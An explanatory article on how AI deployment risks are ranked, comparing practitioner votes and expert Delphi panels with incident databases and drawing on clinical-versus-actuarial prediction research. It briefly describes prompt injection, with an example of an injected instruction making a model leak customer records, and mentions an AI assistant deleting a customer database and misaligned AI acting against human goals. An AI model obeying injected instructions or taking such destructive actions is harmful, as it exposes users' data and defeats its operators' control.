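# Expert Judgment and Incident Data in Ranking AI Deployment Risks

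## What is being ranked, and from which two sources?

Companies, regulators and security teams cannot guard against every failure of an AI system, so they rank the risks. A deployment risk is the chance that an AI system in use causes harm, together with how bad that harm would be. The rankings draw on the opinions of experts and practitioners who build, secure or govern AI systems, and on records of past incidents, which researchers assemble mostly from news reports and public submissions. These two sources often produce different rankings.

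The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the ten most serious security risks of applications that run on large language models. In its August 2026 list, for example, practitioners again put prompt injection first (OWASP, 2026). In a prompt injection, text that reaches the model, such as a user's message or an instruction hidden in a document, changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, a ranking by raw incident counts would have left prompt injection out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. The security company ReversingLabs reported the opposite for misinformation, which practitioners did not rank highly although it appears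 often in incident data.

OWASP's explanation may well be right, but the low count doesn't prove it, because the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare, victims kept quiet, or the people sorting the incidents filed them under another category. Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, said the gap arises because the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data reflect what has caused harm. If he is right, neither ranking shows the other to be wrong.

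### Incidents, hazards and exposure

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. The definition is broad enough to count psychological harm under health and financial loss under property. It also covers harm from development alone, such as copyright infringement during training, which is not a deployment risk in the ordinary sense.

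A hazard, in the same scheme, is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, along with much else. In one near miss in August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). That event provides information about how a particular system fails. On December 1, 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also logged as a hazard a warning by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that advanced AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values. The warning is one person's forecast, so logging it adds expert opinion to a record that was supposed to provide an independent check on expert opinion.

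Severity is how bad the harm is, and Perset and Aranda grade it in steps. A serious incident involves, for example, a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A disaster disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope using its own resources. They leave it to each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious. A plain tally counts every incident equally, regardless of severity. Atherton's roundup of new entries for May to July 2026 includes both a name-reading system that reportedly skipped graduates at an Arizona college ceremony and a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system was reportedly implicated.

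Rating the severity of every incident would help, but the ratings are judgments, so anyone who weights incidents by severity is relying on someone's opinion. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the sample was only ten incidents, the figure could change a lot with more data.

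The OECD's defined terms do not include exposure, which is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, such as miles driven or queries answered. No rate makes sense without it. Atherton groups 18 of the new entries under robots, vehicles and other physical systems, but without the miles and hours behind them, nobody can tell from those entries whether a robotaxi is safer than a delivery robot. The OECD monitor shows incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI events in the news, and the OECD notes that this share has gone down. But the denominator is press coverage, which can grow much faster or slower than use.

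### Choosing categories, ordering them, attaching probabilities

People who say they are ranking risks may be choosing the categories, putting them in order, or assigning a probability to each. A method that works well for one of these tasks can be useless for another.

The choice of categories can decide the ranking. Atherton sorts the 148 new entries into ten groups. Scams and impersonation lead with 27, followed by political influence operations with 25 and failures in legal and other formal records with 19. Synthetic sexual imagery has 12 entries, as does misuse of people's identity and likeness without a fraud motive. Merging those two groups would be reasonable, and the combined group would rank third with 24 entries, even though the incidents themselves would be the same.

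Something similar may affect prompt injection. It is a method of causing harm, and one harm it can cause, the disclosure of sensitive information, is a separate entry on the OWASP list (in second place). When an attacker injects an instruction that makes a model leak customer records, a person sorting incidents could file the case under either heading. A news report will usually describe the leak and may never mention the injection.

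Ordering requires a criterion, and the two obvious ones can give opposite answers. Suppose a company's AI assistant handles ten million requests a year and fails in two ways (the numbers are invented):

| Failure | Incidents per year | Average loss per incident | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer that staff must put right | 1,000 | $200 | $200,000 |
| Deletion of a customer's database | 2 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

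Wrong answers are 500 times as frequent as deletions, but deletions rank first by expected harm because theirs is five times as high. Expected harm is exposure times the probability of failure per use times average severity. For deletions, that is 10,000,000 uses a year × 0.0000002 deletions per use × $500,000 per deletion, or $1 million a year.

A company should usually care about the second ordering, which is also harder to get from records. The ordering reverses if the average deletion costs less than $100,000, and two deletions a year provide little data for estimating that average. If deletions occur independently, about one year in seven will have none. Lost data can be measured in dollars, but the OECD's definition puts injuries, rights violations and environmental damage in the same class of event, and no database can be used to determine how many wrongful arrests equal one injury.

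Studies of incidents tend to fall back on frequency for this reason. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) define risk as the magnitude and likelihood of harm, but the factors they name for setting priorities are how often a risk causes harm and who is exposed to it. They acknowledge that reporting bias may disguise how common each harm is. Their results are more useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, and to whom, than for judging which risk is largest.

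A probability is a stronger claim than a rank. The top risk on a list might have a 30% chance of occurring in a given application this year, or a 0.3% chance, and the list would look the same. To give a probability, someone has to specify an event, a period and a population of systems, such as the chance that a given customer-service agent exposes at least one customer's data within twelve months. Claims in this form are especially useful because one can later test their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Incident counts do not supply such probabilities directly. Scams and impersonation made up 18% of the entries in Atherton's roundup, but he warns against treating the groupings as measures of frequency.

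### How practitioners' opinions become a ranking

Practitioner consensus is the shared view of people who work with AI systems. The simplest of several ways to collect it is a vote, in which participants pick or rank the risks they think matter most and the organisers add up the results. Hundreds of security experts contributed to the OWASP list, and their vote, according to ReversingLabs, counted for three-quarters of the final ranking. A vote is easy to run and produces an order, but it doesn't show how far apart the ranked risks are, and voters may use different criteria.

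In a survey, respondents usually score each risk separately, for example from one to five for likelihood and again for severity. A vote combines these two judgments. A weakness of surveys is that respondents can interpret the scale differently, so one person's "likely" can be another's "unlikely", and averaging the scores does not correct this.

A Delphi study is an anonymous survey of experts, run in several rounds. After each round the experts see the group's answers, often with the reasons people gave, and may revise their own. Anonymity is meant to keep the most senior person from swaying the group. Answers generally move closer together over the rounds, which can mean that the experts learned from each other or merely that those with outlying answers got tired of disagreeing.

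Formal expert elicitation is the most demanding procedure. A facilitator defines a quantity precisely and asks each expert for numerical estimates, often low, middle and high, to capture their uncertainty. Some versions also test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. The process takes hours per expert, so it suits a handful of important quantities better than a list of fifty risks. The methods can also be combined. For example, a Delphi study can ask for probabilities.

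All of them depend heavily on whom the organisers invite. A security engineer who sees attacks on company systems every week may never come across a fake nude image circulating in a school.

### The main public collections of incidents

Researchers commonly use three incident corpora, or collections of incident records. The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, indexes "harms or near harms" from deployed AI, so the Zoox near miss counts there as an incident. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. Its incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026.

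AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent public-interest repository that covers controversies as well as incidents, and ordinary algorithms as well as AI. Li and colleagues combined its entries with those in the AI Incident Database and filtered them by hand, leaving 499 cases in which generative AI was at fault.

The OECD monitor is much larger, with about 19,533 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) explains that the system automatically picks events from news outlets, which it selects by web traffic. Software also writes the labels and the reasons for them, and some are doubtful. One entry from December 1, 2026 classifies the breach of a simulated company network by OpenAI's GPT-6 models during a British test as an incident, on the ground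 that harm had actually occurred, though the same entry also covers real intrusions in Canada. Li and colleagues left the monitor out of their study because of its automatic curation and its broader definition of an incident. These two features explain at least part of the monitor's tenfold lead over the AI Incident Database, so the larger number is not simply a more complete count of the same thing. All three collections miss or over-represent some kinds of event.

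### The MIT taxonomy

Comparing experts with incident records requires sorting both into the same categories, usually those of a risk taxonomy from a group at MIT. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched the literature for existing classifications of AI risk, asked the people who wrote them for more, and followed the citations. They began with 43 documents and had 65 by March 2025, from which they extracted 1,612 risks. They sorted these risks into the existing scheme that fitted best, changed the categories where risks did not fit, and repeated this until the categories no longer needed changing. The result was two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy, which matters more for rankings, has seven domains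 and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 12% | 68% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 4% | 46% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 16% | 71% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 7% | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6 | 19% | 76% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 26% | 75% |

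The percentages show how often people who write taxonomies mention each kind of risk, but they are easy to misread as a ranking. Misinformation's 4% means that these writers gave it few separate entries. It doesn't measure how common or harmful misinformation is.

Expert panels have since rated risks by these categories, and incident researchers use them too. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes an earlier version of the categories, with 23 subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Repository runs a tracker in which language models sort the database's incidents by domain and subdomain.

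The shared categories suit expert ratings better than incident data. Some subdomains describe events, such as fraud or attacks on AI systems, while others describe conditions, such as competitive pressure among AI developers, inadequate regulation or the declining value of human creative work. Experts can rate both, but an incident database mostly records single events. As Li and colleagues point out, harms that build up over months or years are unlikely to appear in one. A category may therefore have few recorded incidents only because its harms are gradual.

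## What did research on clinical and actuarial prediction find?

Anyone who wants to rank AI risks by data rather than opinion can cite psychological research. Since 1928, researchers have compared the accuracy of predictions made by people and by formulas about the same cases, such as prisoners, patients or job applicants. The formulas have usually done at least as well as the people. In clinical (or holistic) prediction, a person weighs the information about a case and reaches a judgment, alone or in a meeting. In actuarial (or mechanical) prediction, a fixed formula combines the information, so the same inputs always give the same answer.

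### From parole to hiring

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the earliest such comparison they knew of, by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He studied 3,000 people paroled in Illinois. For each person, he counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

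Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about 20 comparisons of this kind in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula matched or beat the clinicians in all but one. Meehl scored that one for the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated and it should have counted as a draw.

The book annoyed a lot of clinicians, and many new studies followed. By 1996 Grove and Meehl had 136 studies to draw on, containing 617 comparisons. Grove and four colleagues published the full analysis in 2000. Most of the studies concerned health or human behaviour, including diagnoses, parole violations and success in military training, but a few dealt with business failures or football games. Grove and Meehl counted one method as more accurate only if the gap was at least as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. By that rule formulas were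 more accurate in 64 studies, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more. Training and experience made little difference. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find some kind of prediction at which clinicians excel, but the eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common.

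In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues narrowed the question to mental health practitioners. Across 67 studies from 56 years of research, they found that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall than practitioners. In the strictest subset of comparisons, the gain in accuracy was 13%.

In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) combined 17 studies of prediction at employers and universities, which contained 25 samples of workers or students. The figures below are average correlations between the predictions and what happened later, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

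| Outcome | Formula | Holistic judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Holistic judgment predicted better than the formulas in only one of the 25 samples, a group of 38 students. The formulas' advantage is less certain than it appears in the table, because a formula fitted to one group of people tends to predict less accurately for another. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes.

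Recent reviews of medical predictions are more favorable to human judgment. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, examined 41 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical models. They compared discrimination, the chance that a method assigns a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have the outcome than to one who does not. The median was 0.73 for models and 0.71 for clinicians, where guessing would score 0.5. Of 124 individual comparisons, clinicians did significantly better in 35 and models in 31, with no significant difference in the other 58. The models were better calibrated, but only four studies compared calibration, and 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias.

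The results for diagnosis look similar. *A systematic review of studies comparing diagnostic clinical prediction rules with clinical judgment* (2015) covers 31 studies of 13 medical conditions and concludes that the rules are rarely better than doctors. The method that cleared more patients of disease usually also missed more diagnoses. This suggests that doctors and rules often differ in their threshold for diagnosing disease rather than in how accurately they tell sick patients from healthy ones.

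These results are hard to reconcile with people beating formulas in only eight of 136 studies. Part of the difference may come from how results were counted. Grove and Meehl counted studies with a gap of a certain size, while Colunga-Lozano and colleagues counted individual comparisons that reached statistical significance. Even so, the claim that people almost never beat formulas now looks too strong, at least for medicine. The clinicians put cases in order about as well as the models did, and ranking AI risks is also a matter of ordering. There would be more reason to prefer a formula for estimating the probability of each risk.

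### Why a formula can beat the expert it copies

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argues that experts are good at knowing what to look for and at coding what they see, but bad at combining that information. He cites a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. But a regression (a formula with weights chosen to fit the data) using the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival.

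One reason is that people don't weigh evidence the same way every time. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg took 29 clinicians' ratings of personality-test profiles and worked out a formula for each clinician, using the weights that best reproduced the ratings. He then used each formula to predict whether the patients' actual diagnosis was psychosis or neurosis. For at least 26 of the 29, the formula predicted better than the clinician, even though its weights came only from that clinician's ratings.

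Psychologists analyse this with the lens model, in which a judge predicts an outcome from a set of cues, such as test scores. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, give its equation, which in simplified notation is:

A = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

A is the judge's accuracy, measured as the correlation between predictions and outcomes. E is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome, and S is how consistently the judge applies their own weights. G is how closely predictions made with the judge's weights match those made with the best weights. C measures anything the judge gets right that no weighted sum of the cues would.

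In an invented example, a judge has G = 0.9, E = 0.6, S = 0.8 and C = 0, so her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.43. A formula that applied her own weights every time would be perfectly consistent, so its accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. To beat the formula, she would need enough extra insight to raise C above about 0.23. According to Kuncel and colleagues, C is typically zero or very small.

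Across 35 studies, Kaufmann and Wittmann found that such models of judges were more accurate than the judges themselves. They found no clear evidence that the advantage depended on the field or on whether the judges were experts or novices. Grove and Meehl call the advantage numerically small but robust.

Practice with feedback may not cure the inconsistency. In an earlier study by Goldberg, judges learned immediately after each of 861 judgments whether they had been right, but they still did not do nearly as well as a formula that gave four variables equal weight. Practitioners who rank AI risks rarely get any feedback.

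### Equal weights

That four-variable formula is what Dawes calls an improper linear model, one whose weights nobody has optimised. He tested another on 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. It gave equal weight to entrance-test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college, and its results correlated 0.48 with the faculty's later ratings of the students. A regression with fitted weights correlated 0.38 with those ratings when tested on students who had not been used to fit it. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated 0.19, but that figure is very rough. Dawes had usable committee ratings for only 23 students, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from below zero to above 0.5.

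Dawes also describes two applicants whom a committee would find hard to compare, one with better test scores and the other with better grades. Serious applicants had test scores between 500 and 800 and grade averages between 3.0 and 4.0, so a simple way to give the two measures equal weight is to rescale each from 0 to 1 and add them up:

| Measure | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 750, rescaled to 0.83 | 680, rescaled to 0.60 |
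| Grade average | 3.3, rescaled to 0.30 | 3.7, rescaled to 0.70 |
| Sum | 1.13 | 1.30 |

Rescaling the scores by their range puts applicant B first. Dawes applied the same idea but rescaled by the spread of the scores. Adding the raw numbers would put A first, by 753.3 to 683.7, because test scores vary by hundreds of points and grades by only one. This may be why Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums of raw scores did less well than other formulas.

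Equal weights work because fitted weights need a lot of data. Dawes gives a rule of thumb of 15 to 20 cases per variable before fitted weights do better on new cases. Noisy data can require far more. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) reports a calculation by three finance researchers that an investor with 50 assets would need about 500 years of data before the supposedly optimal weights reliably beat an equal split. Harford adds that the expertise in such a crude model lies in the choice of variables, since an equally simple formula with an irrelevant variable, such as rainfall in Nigeria as a predictor of happy marriages, would be useless.

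### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for overruling a formula. In his example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. A researcher then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is immobilised in a hip cast. The formula has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to be worth including, so it would be absurd to follow it in this case.

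Clinicians often believe they have spotted a broken leg. Grove and Meehl reply that a clinician and a formula are equally accurate wherever they agree. If clinicians were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate overall, and the studies show that they are not. Grove and Meehl admit that this argument treats all disagreements together. Many disagreements come from inconsistent weighting rather than deliberate overrides, and these could hide a smaller number of correct overrides. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two. They suggest that experts should occasionally overrule a formula, but should set a high threshold for doing so.

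The hip cast meets that threshold because anyone can see it and nobody disputes how it affects a person's mobility. An AI deployment can involve similar facts. Suppose a company gave its support assistant permission to delete customer records last week. Last year's logs show no wrongful deletions, but the assistant couldn't delete anything then, so the company should set aside a forecast based on those logs. A security officer's feeling that attackers are about to lose interest in prompt injection doesn't meet the threshold, because neither the fact nor its consequence is certain. Even the new permission shows only that deletions are now possible, not how high they should rank among the risks.

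### Votes, committees, counts and readings

Almost all of this research compares ways of combining information. It does not compare kinds of information, and Meehl kept the two questions apart from the start. Each can be answered in two ways, which gives four ways to produce a ranking of AI risks:

| Source | Formula | Holistic judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | Organisers tally practitioners' votes on the worst risks | A committee discusses the risks until it agrees on an order |
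| Records | Researchers count the incidents in each category | An analyst reads the incident reports and decides which risks matter most |

The studies give some reason to prefer the formula column, provided that the formula uses sensible variables. They favor a tally over a committee, and a count over an analyst's impression. They provide very little evidence for choosing between the rows. The disagreement over the OWASP list is between a vote and an incident count, which are both in the formula column, so citing Meehl to show that the incident count must be the better guide misreads him.

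Formulas can work well even when their inputs are opinions. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study in which a researcher named Wittman predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Her scale combined 30 variables, ranging from fairly objective ones, such as the length of the illness, to speculative ones, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character. Wittman also set the weights by judgment, guided by earlier studies. Across all 343 patients, the scale put about 81% in the right outcome category, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff. The staff probably had an unfair advantage, because the therapy staff also judged the outcomes.

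Wittman's scale used a formula to combine separate observations about each patient, whereas a tallied vote adds up holistic judgments that practitioners have already made about each risk. Adding up votes can cancel out some individual errors, but it doesn't remove the inconsistent weighting of information within each vote. A closer equivalent of Wittman's scale would ask practitioners to rate each risk separately on, say, how many systems are exposed, how easily an attack succeeds and how much damage follows, and would then combine the ratings by a fixed rule.

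Grove and Meehl stress that a mechanical formula is not necessarily actuarial in the strict sense. Insurance actuaries base their figures on what happened to large numbers of people. Tallying votes is mechanical, but the organisers decide how much each vote counts and have no record of outcomes to check whether they chose well.

### What an actuarial ranking of AI risks would need

Burgess could test his count because he knew how each of his 3,000 cases had turned out, including those of people who stayed out of trouble. An incident database is more like a file of parole violators alone. Such a file could show what violators have in common, but not whether those traits make a violation more likely, because they may be just as common among everyone else. Public AI incident databases don't record the uses in which nothing went wrong, so the exposure is unknown.

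There are also too few cases. By Dawes's rule of thumb, fitting a formula that predicts how much harm a risk will do in a year from five of its features would take 75 to 100 risks whose harm is already known, and the MIT taxonomy has 24 subdomains. Treating each deployed system as a case would give far more cases, but someone would then have to choose a reference class, the group of similar cases from which to take a failure rate. A narrower group resembles the system more closely but contains fewer cases. Grove and Meehl point out that ten yes-or-no factors create 1,024 groups. If the roughly 1,800 incidents in the AI Incident Database were spread evenly across that many groups, there would be fewer than two per group.

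AI incidents are also harder to judge than parole violations, which are fairly easy to recognise. Two trained reviewers in the MIT pilot agreed only weakly on how severe AI incidents were. Testing which ranking better predicts next year's incident counts instead would favour the ranking based on last year's counts, because whatever the database missed last year it will probably miss again. An expert vote that correctly identified an under-reported risk would therefore look wrong on this test.

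The process also has to be reasonably stable. Psychologists have often heard the objection that the world changes, and they reasonably reply that change catches out experts as well as formulas. Kuncel and colleagues add that a simple formula stays useful unless a variable that used to predict success starts to predict failure, and they say nobody has observed this in hiring. It could easily happen with AI incidents. If a low count for prompt injection reflects hard work by defenders, as OWASP believes, then a company that cuts its defences because the count is low will see more successful attacks, and a low count would then be a sign of danger. Dawes's simple models need variables that predict the outcome in a known direction, which must stay the same whatever the other variables are. A raw incident count may not meet that condition.

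When there are no usable outcomes, the same researchers recommend building a formula from expert opinion. Dawes suggests combining variables whose direction is clear, even if nobody can measure what they are meant to predict. Kuncel and colleagues would have several experts set the weights. Grove and Meehl propose using a Delphi study to turn a clinic's pooled judgment into a formula. They expect the formula to do at least as well as the clinicians do now, and probably a little better. Goldberg's results make that expectation reasonable, but it can't be tested for AI risks until someone can score the predictions.

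Some narrower problems already come close to meeting the requirements. For example, scores can estimate whether attackers will exploit a known software flaw, because there are many flaws and some of the attacks can be observed. A company can also use its own logs. If its assistant answers millions of questions a year and staff check a random sample, the company can learn which kinds of question produce wrong answers and test a formula on the following month's sample. It can't do the same for an event that has happened only twice, such as the assistant deleting a customer's database.

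## How do expert panels rank AI risks?

When there are too few recorded cases to test a formula, researchers can ask experts instead. In late 2025, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists to assess the 24 risk categories of the MIT taxonomy in a Delphi study. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards.

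### How the panel worked

The researchers emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks, and posted a form where anyone could nominate themselves. To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team could track invitations only for people in the database and nominated colleagues, and 163 of those 826 people (20%) completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Among participants who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities, 24% at other research organisations and 4% at companies building the most advanced AI.

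Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, which let them show, for example, that they expected moderate damage but saw a small chance of disaster. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

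The researchers described each level for ten kinds of harm. Three of the ten are enough to show how the scale works:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2 Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
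| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, experts saw charts of the group's answers, along with anonymous comments and summaries that language models helped write. The form already contained each expert's earlier answers, which saved effort but made it easy to leave them unchanged. In all, 214 of the 272 experts finished all three rounds.

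### The top five

To get a risk's mean severity, the researchers averaged the levels, weighted by the points the experts gave them. These are the five highest scores under business as usual:

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
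| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system acting against human goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

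The order of these five means very little. An expert who moved five of the 100 points up by one level would change a score by 0.05, which is the gap between first and fifth. If individual experts' scores typically differed from the average by only half a point, the average of 80 experts would have a standard error (the typical error from sampling) of 0.5/√80, or about 0.06. Another 80 experts with similar views could easily have put false information first.

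The scale probably pushes the scores together. For a risk that affects the whole world, five years of harm will almost always rank above level 2, so in practice many experts were choosing between three levels. One panelist said that a single court case involving a legal brief with invented citations could easily cost $10,000, which is already enough for level 2.

Scores from different people are also hard to compare. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists may be especially worried about risks in their own field. If weapons specialists are more inclined to worry than discrimination specialists, weapons will rank higher even if the two risks are equally severe.

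The catastrophe probabilities separate the risks somewhat better. Judging by the widths of the intervals, the gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is probably more than sampling error, although the order of the first four remains unclear. Ranking by these probabilities would also move false information out of the top five. The panel expected mitigations to cut the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) by 8 percentage points, to 9%. That implies about 17% under business as usual, compared with about 14% for governance failure and 12.8% for false information.

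The two measures differ because the mean score treats every step on the scale as equal. In money, each step up multiplies the loss by roughly a hundred, and the last step by more. In an invented example, take typical losses of $10 million for level 3, $1 billion for level 4 and $1 trillion for level 5:

| Risk | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.5 | About $0.5 billion |
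| B | 80% | 0% | 20% | 3.4 | About $200 billion |

Risk A has the higher score, but Risk B has about 400 times the expected loss. Anyone ranking risks by expected harm should therefore look at the full spread of answers, not just the mean. The researchers' published data makes this possible.

Mitigations change the order as well. The panel estimated that with mitigations, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 7% for competitive dynamics but would still be 12% for environmental harm, the same as for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. A government that already plans to act might therefore give environmental harm more attention than the headline list suggests. The evidence for this is thin, though, because environmental harm had the fewest raters and the experts may have pictured very different policies. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigations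 short because they feared that specific figures, such as a share of GDP, would sway the answers.

### Averages and disagreement

The 21.5% figure is not a consensus. An average probability of 10% for a catastrophe can come from ten experts who all say 10%, or from nine who say 2% and one who says 82%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralisation. The experts agreed much more about who was most exposed to the risks. The researchers did not test the severity ratings for consensus because, they said, the usual thresholds don't suit probability distributions.

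The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is the average probability that experts gave to the worst level, "Catastrophic". MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive page of results, makes this sound like the share of experts who predicted a catastrophe, because it describes its bars as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic". The experts did not choose a single level.

### Concern and severity

The researchers also asked all the experts, whether or not they claimed relevant expertise, to choose up to three of the 24 risks that most concerned them over the same five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each one. Roughly twice that share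 chose the leading risk, though almost three-quarters of the experts did not.

Two risks from the severity list, competitive dynamics and false information, are not among the panel's top five concerns. The rankings differ more on overreliance and unsafe use (people trusting or depending on AI too much), which came 8th among the panel's concerns but 20th by severity.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more salient to people outside the field, or that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't capture well. The second explanation fits overreliance, because the ten kinds of harm don't include emotional dependence or the loss of a person's ability to think for themselves. One panelist chose overreliance because it develops silently and is hard to reverse, and deliberately passed over risks that seemed likely to be fixed soon. Those are sensible criteria for choosing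 what to worry about, but they don't measure severity.

The choice of respondents could matter too, since 272 people could vote on concerns but only the 111 who claimed expertise in overreliance could rate its severity. Because both the question and the respondents changed, the two rankings alone can't show which made the difference. Someone could use the published data to check whether those 111 people were more or less likely than the others to name overreliance as a concern.

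### Do the probabilities fit together?

If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and they are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times, or about 15%. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 is therefore:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85, or 85%

Using the higher figures for the top five risks raises the figure for the whole list to about 91%. Many people who would accept 10% for one risk would probably balk at 91% for the list.

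But the risks are clearly not independent. Suppose each risk has a 46% chance of causing a catastrophe in 20% of possible futures and a 1% chance in the other 80%. Averaged over all futures, each risk still has a 10% chance (0.2 × 46% + 0.8 × 1%), but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 33%. In the extreme case, where the other catastrophes happen only if the most likely one does, the chance of at least one is 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities. It can't be lower, because whenever dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe, at least one has happened.

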